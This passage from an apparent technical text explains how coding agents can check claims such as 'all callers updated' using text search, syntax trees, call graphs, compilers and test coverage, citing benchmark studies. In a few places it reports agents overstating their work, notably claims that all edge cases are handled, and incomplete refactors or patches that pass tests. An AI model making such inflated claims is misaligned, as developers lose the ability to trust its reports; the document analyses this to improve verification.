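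A search also covers only the repository it runs in. Beer (2022), writing for Project Zero, Google's team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, described flaws affecting phones with Mali graphics processors. The processor vendor had fixed the flaws in its own code, but phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo were still vulnerable because the fixes had not reached them.

### Searching the syntax tree

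A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, whose nodes are parts of the code such as definitions, calls and arguments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests matching against this tree for structural queries, such as finding every function that calls a given interface. Semgrep and ast-grep search code in many programming languages this way. Coccinelle, which Linux kernel developers use, searches and rewrites C code.

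In Semgrep or ast-grep, the pattern `load_config($X)` describes the old calls, with `$X` standing for any single expression. The search then works as follows:

1. The tool parses each source file. The text `load_config(path)` becomes a call node that has a function name and a list of one argument.
2. It parses the pattern in the same way and keeps `$X` as a placeholder.
3. It compares every node in every tree with the pattern. A node matches if it is a call, the function's name is `load_config`, and there is exactly one argument.
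4. It prints the location of each match.

Text searches don't reliably count arguments. Suppose one of the direct calls is `load_config(join(root, "app.toml"))`. It passes one argument but contains a comma, so an agent that searched for unrepaired calls by looking for those without a comma would mistake it for a repaired one. In the syntax tree, the comma belongs to `join`. A tree search also finds calls with a space before the bracket or arguments spread over several lines. It ignores comments and functions with similar names, such as `reload_config(`, which a text search for `load_config(` would return.

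The pattern finds the 11 direct calls before the agent's edit and none afterwards, but four broken call sites remain. The line `map(load_config, paths)` passes the function without calling it, and the `getattr` line does not contain its name. Semgrep can recognise the call through the import alias if the pattern gives the function's full name, `settings.load_config`, while ast-grep matches only the code as written. Both tools skip ignored files by default. Like a text search, a tree search finds every match for its pattern only in the files that it opened and could parse.

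### Checking a search

The agent in the example might check its work by searching for `load_config(` again. It would find the definition and the same 11 calls, each now with two arguments, and conclude that its work was correct. The repeated search could reveal a mistake in one of those 11 edits, but it would miss the other four call sites for the same reason the original search did.

A more reliable check starts by determining which files to search. The command `rg --files` lists the files that ripgrep would search, and running it again with the filters off (`-uuu`) adds most of the files skipped by default. The agent then records the exact query, its options and the folder it covered, because "no matches" means little without them. A personal configuration file can change ripgrep's behaviour without appearing in the command, so the recorded command should also include `--no-config`, which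 makes ripgrep ignore that file.

Counting matches before and after the edit exposes a misspelt query, because it finds none either time. The right count afterwards depends on the task. Adding an argument leaves the count for `load_config(` at 12, but removing or renaming something should bring the count for the old name to zero, apart from uses the agent keeps on purpose.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in a Scale AI benchmark that that test would have caught. One task asked agents to replace two functions with a new one, and explicitly told them to delete the old function `SetMain` and two fields that stored its data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function but left `SetMain` and both fields in place. A search for `SetMain` would have refuted any claim that the old code was gone.

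The agent also needs to record whether it changed each match, left it alone for a stated reason, or found that it was not a real occurrence. These outcomes must add up to the total number of matches. For `load_config(`, 11 repaired calls and one definition make 12. Checking the total catches a match that the agent skipped in the middle of a long list.

Finally, the agent varies the query. In the `load_config` project, four further searches lead to all the broken calls:

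| Search | What it adds | Broken call it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| `load_config(`, with ignored files included | One line in the generated file | The call in the generated file |
| `load_config`, without the bracket | Import lines, comments, documentation, uses of the function as a value | The `map` line, and the import that creates the alias `lc` |
| `lc(`, in the file with that import | Calls through the alias | `lc(path)` |
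| `load_` | Every name or string that contains it | The `getattr` line |

The example makes the method look easier than it is because the reader already knows what is missing. An agent that doesn't suspect names built from strings has no reason to search for `load_`, and another program might assemble the name from pieces too short to search for. Wider queries also return more irrelevant lines, and someone has to read them all or check only a sample, which is weaker evidence. Even after careful searches, the claim "all callers updated" has only not been refuted so far, although the narrower claims about strings are established.

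### How completely agents find the places to edit

Recall is the share of true cases that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are true cases. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, measured both for agents that used either text search or a language server, a background program that analyses a project and can, for example, list every place the code uses a function. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had to list every call site of five functions in requests, a popular Python library. In another, agents had to rename six functions, each used in two to six files.

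| | Text search | Language server |
|---|---|---|
| Listing call sites: recall | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Listing call sites: precision | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Renaming: share of affected files fully converted | 100% | 93.0% |
| Renaming: share of attempts with nothing missed | 100% | 67% |

With either tool, the agents' lists lacked about a third of the expected entries. Xu attributes this to a lack of thoroughness, because changing the tool did not help. Another possible cause is the answer key, which Xu took from pyright, a Python analysis tool that includes import lines in its list of references. An agent asked for call sites may reasonably have left those out. This would explain why the agents got a perfect score on the one function used in only one file, where no import is necessary. It would also explain why, with text search, three Claude models of very different ability got the same combined score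 for precision and recall, which would be an odd coincidence if thoroughness set the limit. If the agents did leave out import lines, their recall of actual calls was better than two thirds.

The language server's advantage in precision depends on how distinctive the names are. In hono, a web framework with functions called `html` and `stream`, about half of the call sites that agents listed after text searches were wrong. In a library with unusual function names, agents made no such errors with text search, and the language server had no advantage.

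Text search did better at renaming because a rename has to change the name wherever it appears in the text. The language server's results left out a comment that mentioned `default_hooks()`, since a comment does not use the function, so the old name remained there. When the results included the lines around each reference, agents missed nothing in 83 percent of attempts, but they still missed that comment in others.

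The experiment also exposed a more dangerous gap when Xu asked pyright for all references to a function right after starting the tool. Pyright returned only one, the definition itself, and still returned only one after 40 seconds. Once every source file was open, it returned 14. An agent that relied on the early answer could report that the function had no callers, and nothing in the output would show that the search was incomplete. Xu calls the study preliminary. It used a few small libraries that the models had probably seen in training, so the mechanisms are better supported than the percentages.

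Text search also did well in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), which used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports. In 83.2 percent of tasks, the top five guesses of an agent based on grep included every function that needed changing, compared with 59.5 percent for an agent that navigated a graph of the code. But bug fixes are often confined to one place. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a related set, change only one file.

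Shi and colleagues built a harder set of 170 refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour. The best agent completed 41.2 percent of them. The developers' solutions changed an average of 11.5 source files. About 90 percent of the developers' solutions stayed within 20 files, while 90 percent of the solutions from the two agents examined stayed within about ten. A smaller change can still be complete, but in the logged runs, agents often found and edited the central files, then stopped before they reached outlying call sites, documentation, configuration and test data.

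Code can pass its tests and still contain such leftovers. Raghavendra and colleagues found that models passed the tests on 60 to 80 percent of the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas. Pass rates were about 15 to 40 points lower on a checklist that also covered removing old code. Even the best model missed call sites in a meaningful share of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both benchmarks, so current agents probably do better.

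A more recent result suggests that finding the files is only part of the problem. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI reviewers on code changes that introduced security flaws. The reviewers caught 69.6 percent of the flaws whose cause lay in one file, but 38.5 percent of those whose cause was spread over five or more. The diff they received already contained nearly all of the relevant files, so they had little searching to do.

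### Searching for relatives of a known bug

Security researchers call the search for repeated mistakes "variant analysis". Stone (2022) defines it as looking for vulnerabilities similar to a reported one, for example by searching for the same bug pattern elsewhere or auditing the affected component more thoroughly.

Project Zero became interested in searching code for every occurrence of a bug through zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, calls a patch "correct" if it stops all exploitation of a bug and "comprehensive" if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed. Calling a patch comprehensive therefore makes a universal claim. Six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public.

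One of the six was the fourth in a series of similar flaws in Internet Explorer's script engine. In each case, the engine's memory manager failed to track a variable while running a callback, which is a function supplied by the web page. Attackers first exploited this through one kind of callback in 2018, then through the callback that sorts a list in 2019. Microsoft's patch did not stop even the 2019 attack, and a second patch had to fix that and cover a third kind of callback. The 2020 version used the sorting callback again, but through a function's named arguments. A text search for the mistake would have been little help, because the mistake was a missing step, which leaves no text to match.

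According to Stone, at least nine of the 18 exploited zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of bugs that developers had already patched. Google (2023) put the figure for the whole year at 17 of 41. In some cases the developers had blocked the route that the known attack used but left the underlying fault in place. These figures do not show what share of all patches is incomplete, because they cover only bugs that attackers exploited and defenders noticed.

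AI agents can now do this kind of search. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 looked for vulnerabilities in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. Random testing and reading the code had produced nothing significant. The model then read the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function. One of them lacked the protection that the fix had added, and the model built a file that made the program crash there. This method replaced a vague search for a repeated mistake with a search for a function's name, followed by a judgment about each match.

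BugStone, a system from *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025), automates these steps. A language model turns a patch into a written rule and identifies the functions involved. The system then collects the code that uses those functions, and the model judges whether each piece breaks the rule. Of 400 sampled findings, 246 were real violations, a precision of about 62 percent. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the bugs similar to a given one.

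Some systems instead search outward from each edit until they find nothing new. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes a tool that does this for groups of related names. After each round of renaming, it follows data and control flow from the edited places to new candidate files, and it stops when a round adds none. According to the paper, this can miss files linked only by a shared concept or a naming convention. Some occurrences may therefore remain when the tool stops.

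### Incomplete fixes by AI agents

An agent that repairs a vulnerability often starts from one input that triggers it and checks the repair by rerunning that input. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass every such check even though the program can still reach the fault by another route.

In an example from *PatchBench* (2026), a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, packed a function's arguments inconsistently. The program crashed later, in the separate component that ran the translated code. An agent added a check where it crashed, and the reported input stopped causing the crash. But the compiler still produced the malformed code, and inputs that had never caused a crash continued to misbehave.

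Manual review can find many faults that automatic checks miss. *SoK* (2026), a review of a cybersecurity competition for AI systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA, examined patches from two baseline agents. Reviewers found faults in 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other, although all of these had passed every automatic check. Incomplete fixes were one of several causes, so they account for at most these shares of the patches.

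*PatchIsland* (2026), another repair system, produced correct patches in 27 of 28 cases for vulnerabilities that a competition's organisers had intended entrants to find, but in only 4 of 14 for unintended ones. One vulnerable program handled the letters t, f and n in separate branches. The known input triggered the flaw in the branch for t, but the other two branches also contained undetected vulnerabilities.

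Patches do worst when someone is looking for gaps in them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set an AI defender against an AI attacker. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. Many of the rounds belonged to the same continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials, and few ordinary patches face such a persistent attacker straight away.

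Human developers also leave fixes incomplete. *P2Patch* (2026) traced routes to known vulnerabilities that remained open after the official fixes. Later changes closed some of these routes, occasionally without any record that a defect had existed, but others were still open in August 2026. Not all are exploitable, because an attacker may be unable to reach the code.

Models trained to detect vulnerabilities offer limited assurance that a fix is complete. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), their recall was 7 to 28 percent lower for flaws that remained after an incomplete fix than for ordinary flaws. They often gave the same answer for a function before the fix, after the partial fix and after the final fix, apparently because the versions differed by only a few lines.

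## Using static analysis to find every caller

"All callers updated" is a claim about which code uses a function, but a text search only matches names. Static analysis examines code without running it, and many static analysis tools produce a call graph, a map of which functions may call which others. An agent can look up `load_config` in the call graph and list its callers, even those that call it by another name.

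### How a tool builds a call graph

Each function is a node in the graph, and an edge from one function to another means that the first may call the second. Direct calls are the easiest to handle. For `load_config(path)`, the tool finds the definition that the name refers to at that point in the file, following imports into other files if necessary. If a file imports `load_config` as `lc`, the tool resolves the alias the same way, so `lc(path)` produces the same kind of edge.

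Method calls are harder. A method is a function that belongs to a class, and several classes can have methods with the same name. Suppose a Java program calls `source.read()`, and the classes `FileSource`, `WebSource` and `TestSource` each have their own `read`. Which one runs depends on the kind of object that `source` holds at that moment. Programmers call this choice dispatch. Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024), in *Total Recall?*, compare three standard ways of dealing with it:

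- Class hierarchy analysis adds an edge to every `read` that the declared type of `source` allows, which here means all three.
- Rapid type analysis keeps only the classes that the program creates objects from. If nothing creates a `TestSource`, that edge disappears.
- Control-flow analysis tracks which objects can end up in `source`. If only `FileSource` objects can, one edge remains.

Each refinement should remove only calls that cannot happen. Helm and colleagues tested this by running four Java programs on large collections of inputs and recording the calls. These are their results for Batik, a graphics toolkit, with an analysis framework called OPAL:

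| Method | Edges in the graph | Share of edges seen in a run | Share of recorded calls in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy analysis | 5.0 million | 0.9% | 93.1% |
| Rapid type analysis | 314,000 | 9.1% | 59.5% |
| Control-flow analysis | 129,000 | 21.6% | 58.2% |

The refined graphs are far smaller but leave out many calls that did happen. An agent can choose between a nearly complete list that is too long to read and a shorter list with large gaps.

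Programs can also store functions in variables and pass them to other functions. Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *PyCG*, describe a tool that handles this in Python. In their example, a method called `apply` takes a message and a function, which it knows as `func`, and calls `func` on the message. One line of the program passes `encrypt` to `apply`, and another passes `decrypt`. The tool works as follows:

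1. It records every assignment as a link from a name to its possible values. Passing an argument counts as an assignment, so `func` gets links to both `encrypt` and `decrypt`.
2. It goes through the code again and again until it finds no new links, since one link can reveal others.
3. It then visits every call. At the call to `func`, it follows the links and adds edges from `apply` to `encrypt` and to `decrypt`.

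PyCG includes calls from both branches of an `if` statement without working out which one will run, so its call graph can contain calls that never happen.

### Thirteen of fifteen

Suppose an agent runs an analysis of this kind on the files under version control in the `load_config` project. The analysis resolves aliases and function values, and it includes a description of what built-in functions such as `map` do with their arguments. (PyCG has no such description.)

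| Call sites | What the analysis has to work out | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 11 direct calls | Which definition the name refers to | 11 |
| `lc(path)` | That the import makes `lc` a name for `load_config` | 1 |
| `map(load_config, paths)` | That `map` calls the function it receives | 1 |
| `getattr(settings, "load_" + kind)(path)` | Which strings `kind` can hold when the program runs | 0 |
| Direct call in the ignored generated file | Nothing difficult, but the file has to be in the analysis | 0 |

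The analysis finds 13 of the 15 call sites. Its main advantage over text search is that it finds calls made through an alias without the agent having to suspect that the alias exists. Adding the generated file to the analysis would raise the total to 14. The last call is harder to find because its target depends on a value that may come from a user or a settings file.

To check every call site, an agent also needs a tool that records the location of each call. Some call graphs leave this out. In Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel's *DyPyBench* (2024), a collection of Python projects for testing analysis tools, a graph has only one edge from one function to another, however many times the first calls the second. If a function calls `load_config` on two lines and the agent repairs only one, the graph looks the same as if it had repaired both.

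### What a sound call graph would prove

A sound analysis lists everything that can happen when the program runs, though it may also list things that cannot. If an agent checked a sound analysis's list of calls to `load_config` and found that every call supplied both arguments, this would establish "all callers updated" for the analyzed code, because any call that can happen with only one argument would have been on the list. Calls on the list that can never happen take the agent time to check but do not weaken the proof.

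A sound call graph would therefore give a reason to believe that the list of cases is complete, which the agent's text search did not provide.

No algorithm can compute the exact call graph of every program, since it would have to account for all possible runs. A sound graph only has to contain the exact one. A graph in which any function may call any function is therefore sound, but it is useless because the agent would have to inspect the whole project. The practical difficulty is making a graph that is both sound and small.

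Livshits and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of made deliberately unsound choices. A typical tool covers all possible behaviour for most language features but leaves out some that are hard to predict. One is reflection, which lets a program look up its own functions by name while it runs, as the `getattr` line does. Another is `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code. Unless a tool can determine that text in advance, it may treat `eval` as if it did nothing. Livshits and colleagues call such an analysis "soundy", meaning mostly sound, with specific and well-identified exceptions.

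Their reason is that covering these features fully would usually make the results too imprecise to use. A call to an unknown function could reach any function, so the tool would have to add an edge to every one. The extra edges also slow the analysis down, often so much that it can't handle large programs.

Livshits and colleagues add that many uses of static analysis don't need soundness. A bug finder that misses a tenth of the calls can still find bugs in the rest, but a single missed caller makes a universal claim false. A soundy analysis could still support a narrower claim if its exceptions were fully known. The agent could search for reflection and `eval`, and if the project contained neither, the list of callers would be complete. But Livshits and colleagues warn that nearly all real programs use such features, and that papers often mention the exceptions only in passing. The approach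 also fails if the analysis has other gaps, and measurements show that it often does.

### How many calls the tools miss

Researchers usually measure a call graph's recall by running the program, recording the calls it makes and checking how many of them are in the graph. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (Sui, Dietrich and colleagues, 2020) does this for Java programs, and *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) does it for Android apps. *DyPyBench* includes a similar test of PyCG. Salis and colleagues had instead compared PyCG with graphs that one of them made by hand, which took about ten hours per project.

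| Study | Code | What the researchers counted | Share in the static graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, 2020 | 31 Java programs | Functions that ran | 88.4% (median) |
| Salis and colleagues, 2021 | 5 Python packages | Calls in graphs made by hand | 69.9% (average) |
| *DyPyBench*, 2024 | 39 Python projects | Calls that ran | 49% |
| Samhi and colleagues, 2024 | 126 Android apps, 13 tools | Functions that ran | 39% (average) |

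The figures are not directly comparable, partly because some count functions and others count calls. A call graph contains a function if it includes any route to that function, even if it lacks most of the function's callers. Helm and colleagues report that one analysis of Batik found 65.4 percent of the functions that ran but only 30.0 percent of the calls. The Java median of 88.4 percent is therefore probably too optimistic for an agent that needs every caller.

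The Python figure of 49 percent is probably too pessimistic. PyCG often leaves out calls to methods of Python's built-in types, such as the string method that strips spaces, and these account for 59 percent of the functions missing from its graphs. About another 12 percent are counted as missing because the two tools named the same function differently. Neither problem would normally hide a caller of a project's own `load_config`. But the 49 percent also excludes 11 projects on which PyCG crashed or ran out of time or memory.

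In the Android study, the tools missed 61 percent of the functions that ran. An Android app relies on a framework to call many of its functions. For example, when an app starts a background task by calling `execute()`, the framework then calls the app's `doInBackground()`. No line in the app makes that second call, so a tool must model the framework to include it. In Java, Sui and colleagues found that tools missed functions mainly because of objects that came from code outside Java and calls that the Java system made itself. Calling functions directly through reflection was a smaller cause. Support for such dynamic features raised median recall to 93.5 percent but made the analysis much slower.

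Any call that was recorded while a program ran but is absent from the call graph is a definite miss. The percentages are less certain because different inputs would make the programs run different code. Samhi and colleagues ran each app for five minutes with random taps and other inputs, which executed 8 percent of its functions on average.

Results also depend heavily on the tool. *Tai-e* (2022) reports that its Java analysis included 91.3 percent of recorded calls on average, compared with 68.4 percent for an older framework, Doop. If misses were independent, an analysis that finds 91.3 percent of calls would find all 15 callers of a function only about a quarter of the time.

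A tool's measured recall can depend heavily on which functions are counted. In *Where Call Graphs Fall Short*, a more recent Android study, Islam and Guan (2026) recorded which functions from a list of security-sensitive ones each app used. For 261 apps that five tools could all analyse, Gator's call graphs contained a median of 95.6 percent of these functions, and FlowDroid's contained 36.8 percent. Yet Gator had one of the lowest recall scores in the study by Samhi and colleagues, who counted all functions. Gator's graphs were also huge, with a median of about 1.67 million edges, and it produced no graph for 322 of the 1,055 apps in the full collection. An agent therefore can't assume that a tool's published recall holds for the callers of one particular function.

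### When the tool finds no route to a function

Some work reports claim that nothing uses a piece of code, perhaps to justify deleting it. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested conclusions of this kind by running the programs. They used Joern, an open-source tool that turns a program into a searchable graph. Their own software starts from the program's entry points, where execution begins, and follows the calls Joern identified. It labels every function it can't get to "not reachable". A security team might then ignore any warnings about those functions.

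The researchers ran two Python programs, asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which looks for a website's subdomains. In asciinema, the software labelled 123 of 134 functions unreachable, but 113 of the 123 ran. The project's own test script ran 86 of them. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions labelled unreachable ran. These are minimum error counts, since functions that did not run in these tests might run in others. A version of Joern from October 2026 gave the same negative results.

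These error rates do not describe Python programs in general. The researchers chose the two programs because Joern's graph disagreed with a graph made by hand, which made errors more likely. The results also depend on how the software queries Joern. A query that also followed references to functions would have reached 10 more of the 123 functions in asciinema and no more in Sublist3r.

The causes are more widely relevant because they include everyday Python. A `with` block, which programmers use to open a file and make sure it closes, can run one function on entry and another on exit. Code that seems to read a stored value can run a function if the value is a Python property. Neither looks like a call or involves `eval` or a name built from strings, so an agent that searched only for those well-known exceptions would have missed these gaps.

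Other missing calls involved classes and functions passed as values. asciinema stores a class for each of its commands, such as record and play, and later creates an object from the class that the user's command selects. Joern did not connect the two steps. Adding three missing edges made reachable 27 of the functions that had run. A fourth edge, for a parameter whose default value is a function, added 23 more. Together, the four edges explain 50 of the 113 errors in asciinema.

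An edge missing from the call graph does less damage when an agent only wants a function's direct callers, because it hides just one caller. When the agent wants to know whether any code in use leads to the function, one missing edge near the start of the program can make everything beyond it look unused. An agent therefore needs stronger evidence than a graph search that found no route before it reports that nothing uses a function.

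Graphs made by hand were incomplete too. In Sublist3r, the researchers observed 87 direct calls, and 21 of them were missing from the hand-made graph, one of the five that Salis and colleagues used to measure PyCG's recall. In asciinema, 34 of 145 were missing, although some of these were property reads and `with` blocks, which whoever made the graph may not have counted as calls.

### Adding "unknown" as an answer

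A tool that must choose between "reachable" and "unreachable" will give a definite answer even where its graph is full of gaps. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski added a third answer, "unknown". Their software changes "unreachable" to "unknown" if it finds signs of a gap near the function. For example, the function may have no edges, or a name that marks it as private or as one that Python calls automatically.

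This rule corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, mostly because of the functions' names. But it did not change the answer for any of the five security warnings in functions wrongly labelled unreachable. Many of the remaining errors came from a missing edge several calls earlier, which a check of the function's surroundings could not detect.

Someone has to investigate each "unknown" answer. A useful rule would change the wrong "unreachable" answers and leave the correct ones alone, but the researchers could not measure whether theirs did. Only 15 of the "unreachable" answers in the two programs had not been contradicted by the test runs, and the rule changed five of those. When the researchers treated programs as libraries, in which outside code may call any public function, the rule changed every "unreachable" to "unknown", so the tool never wrongly dismissed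 a function but saved no work.

An alternative is to attach the uncertainty to the line that the tool could not interpret. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, built a system called CGRizz that does this for three Java tools, WALA, OPAL and Soot. It first learns from example programs:

1. CGRizz runs a program and looks for calls that happened but are missing from the tool's graph.
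2. An AI agent reads the program and the tool's source code and proposes a cause. In one example, the program looks up a class by a name held in a variable, and OPAL can handle only names written out in full.
3. The agent's explanation has to pass three checks. Code added to the program must detect the pattern as it runs, a small test program must reproduce the missing call, and a warning inserted into the tool must appear when the tool reaches the pattern.
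4. The warnings stay in the tool, so they also appear when someone analyses a new program, without any need to run it.

CGRizz found 1,459 missing calls. It successfully investigated 151 of them individually, and a manual audit confirmed the cause of each. It assigned another 1,227 to causes it had already confirmed. When the researchers reinvestigated 100 of these, 86 had the assigned cause.

The researchers estimated how well the warnings work on unfamiliar code by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the programs and learning warnings from the rest. The warnings covered 74.0 percent of the missing calls in the held-out programs for WALA, 82.2 percent for Soot and 92.3 percent for OPAL. The WALA result varied widely between rounds. These figures assume that a warning learned from one missing call would appear for every other call in its group. In a direct test on eight new programs, the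 warnings identified 23 of the 29 causes of missing calls.

A call graph without warnings may still be incomplete. The researchers also didn't measure how many warnings were false alarms, because a call that did not happen in their runs might happen in others. A developer therefore can't tell from these results how many harmless lines they would have to inspect for every real gap.

In the `load_config` project, an analysis with such warnings could return 13 call sites and flag the `getattr` line as unresolved. The agent could then read that line and repair it. But the agent would get no warning about the generated file, because the analysis never opened it.

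Another option is to rewrite the unresolved line. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent the reports on 47 missing calls and asked it to remove the cause without changing what the program did. The agent succeeded for 30, judged by new tests and a fresh analysis. In the example project, it could replace the `getattr` expression with a dictionary that lists the function for each `kind`. Whether this helps depends on the tool, since PyCG found all the calls in 11 of 12 small tests with functions stored in dictionaries, while Joern missed the call in a similar test.

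### Looking up references

A language server, the kind of background program that Xu compared with text search, solves a simpler problem than building a call graph. It works out which definition each name in a project refers to, then follows those links backward to list the references to a function.

For a signature change, a language server's list of references can be more useful than a list of calls. The line `map(load_config, paths)` refers to the function, so the server can list it without analyzing what `map` does. If the server also follows aliases, it can find the same 13 call sites as the analysis above, along with the import lines and the definition. Like that analysis, it misses the `getattr` line.

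Callers of methods are harder to find, especially in code without type declarations. To decide whether `source.read()` refers to a particular `read`, the language server has to infer the type of `source`. If it can't, it may leave the line out of the results without warning the developer. Livshits and colleagues include code navigation among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness, which here means missing some references. Someone browsing a project doesn't usually need every reference, but an agent that claims to have updated all of them does.

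The agent can compare the language server's list of callers with the results of a text search. A line that appears only in the search results may be a comment, a different function with the same name, or a reference that the language server missed. A line that appears only in the language server's list is probably a use through an alias. The comparison won't reveal call sites that both methods miss.

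### Changing the signature and rebuilding

In a statically typed language such as Java or Rust, the compiler checks the arguments of each call before the program can run. The agent can therefore find callers by adding the required argument to the function's definition and rebuilding the whole project. The compiler then reports an error at every call that still has the old form. Each error is a counterexample to "all callers updated". The agent repairs these calls and rebuilds until no errors remain.

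A call graph tool or language server may leave out a call without warning when it can't work out what the call refers to, but a compiler fails the build when it can't match an ordinary call to a definition. Rafieian and colleagues point out that a sound type system achieves this by restricting programmers to code that it can analyse soundly. A complete build without errors establishes that every statically typed call in the compiled code supplies both arguments.

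Other callers can escape the check for several reasons:

- **Optional arguments.** If the new argument has a default value, calls without it are still valid and the compiler accepts them. The same happens if the old version of the function remains available under the same name. The agent can make the argument compulsory for one build, or temporarily rename the function, to make the compiler reveal every caller.
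- **Reflection.** A Java program can look up a function from a piece of text and call it while running. The compiler accepts the line, and the call fails later.
- **Untyped code.** Some languages let programmers turn off type checks for particular values, and Livshits and colleagues note that even TypeScript's type system is unsound by design. Python has no compulsory check, but a separate type checker can do a similar job. With suitable settings, it could report 13 of the calls in the example. It would accept the `getattr` line, since the result of that expression could be anything.
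- **Code outside the build.** A build for Linux may skip code that only Windows uses, and a standard build may leave out tests or optional features. Generated code is often easier, because a full build may create and compile it even if version control ignores it.

The compiler checks only the number and types of the arguments, so an agent could silence every error by passing the same meaningless value as the second argument in all 15 places. The claim that every caller supplies two arguments would then be true, but the program might not work.

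Rebuilding the whole project matters because the file the agent edited may compile without errors on its own. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had language models reorganise individual files from 15 Java projects. Their software detected at least one broken caller elsewhere in the project for 106 of the 1,455 complete results (7.3 percent). The researchers chose files that other code depended on, so the rate may be lower for ordinary files.

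Even a full build finds only the callers inside its own project. If other projects call a published function that has changed, those calls fail when developers next rebuild against the new version. A Java program compiled against the old version may start normally with the new one and fail only when it reaches the old call. An agent can avoid these failures by keeping the old form of the function alongside the new one, but then the compiler will no longer report the callers in the agent's own project that still use the old form.

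## Test coverage and the claim that all edge cases are handled

Agents usually rely on tests to show that a program gives the right results, not only that its calls have the right form. An agent may report that all edge cases are handled and that every test passes with 100 percent coverage, as though the tests proved the claim. Yang and colleagues found that overstated claims about handling conditions were among the most common kinds of misreporting.

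### From "all edge cases" to a list

An edge case is an input or situation at the limits of what a program must handle. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) gives boundary values, special input patterns and extreme conditions as examples. Such descriptions help a programmer think of cases, but they don't show when the list is complete. The researchers ran the reference solutions to 164 short programming problems against about 80 times as many tests as the problems originally had, and 21 solutions failed. They excluded five of the 21 from their analysis because the problem descriptions were too ambiguous to show whether the failure was an edge-case bug.

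Two long-established techniques turn a clear rule into a list of tests. Suppose the settings file in the `load_config` project contains a timeout, the number of seconds the program waits for a reply. The timeout must be a whole number from 1 to 60, but debug mode removes the upper limit.

Input partitioning divides the possible inputs into groups that the rule treats alike. A timeout can be below 1, from 1 to 60, or above 60, and debug mode can be on or off, which makes six groups. The tester tries at least one input from each. Boundary-value analysis adds the values on either side of each limit, because programmers often set a limit one too high or too low. In this example the values are 0, 1, 60 and 61, and testing each with debug mode on and off makes eight tests.

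For eight passing tests to establish that the program handles every input, the six groups must include all possible inputs, and the program must treat all members of a group alike. But the groups leave out 2.5 and the word "ten", both of which the rule forbids, and a missing timeout, which the rule doesn't cover. The program might also contain a special case for 30 seconds that none of the tests checks.

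Whoever sets the requirements has to decide whether the list of edge cases is complete. An agent can propose a list, but if it also judges the list, any case it never thought of will be missing from both the code and the tests. The agent can let the developer judge by reporting, for example, "I tested timeouts of 0, 1, 60 and 61 seconds with debug mode on and off, but I didn't test missing or non-numeric values."

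### What coverage measures

Suppose the agent writes this function to enforce the rule:

```python
def valid_timeout(seconds, debug):
    ok = False
    if seconds < 60 or debug:
        ok = True
    return ok
```

Coverage is the share of some kind of code element that a test run executes. Three tests are enough to reach 100 percent on three increasingly strict measures:

| Test | `seconds < 60` | `debug` | Result | Measure that reaches 100% |
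|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, debug off | true | false | valid | Statement coverage |
| 90 seconds, debug off | false | false | invalid | Branch coverage |
| 90 seconds, debug on | false | true | valid | MC/DC |

Statement coverage counts the statements that the tests run, and the test with 30 seconds runs all four statements. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so it also requires a test in which the whole `if` expression is false.

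Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. The two tests with debug mode off differ only in whether `seconds < 60` is true, and the two tests with 90 seconds differ only in `debug`. In each pair, the two results differ. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, but 11 tests can be enough for MC/DC. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) points out that the aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for the most critical airborne software.

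The function returns the right answer in all three tests but has two faults. It rejects a timeout of 60 seconds because the programmer wrote `<` where the rule requires `<=`. The tests run this line three times, but never with 60, the only value for which the two operators give different results. The function also accepts a timeout of 0 because it doesn't check the lower limit. A coverage tool can't flag the missing check because there is no line or branch to list as unexecuted. The eight boundary tests expose both faults because they are based on the rule rather than the code.

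Full coverage establishes a universal claim about the code, that the tests ran every statement or branch. "All edge cases are handled" is a universal claim about inputs, and passing tests with full coverage show only that it hasn't been refuted so far. Low coverage is more informative, because test results can't support any claim about what a branch does if no test ran it, such as the branch for an empty settings file.

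### Running code without checking it

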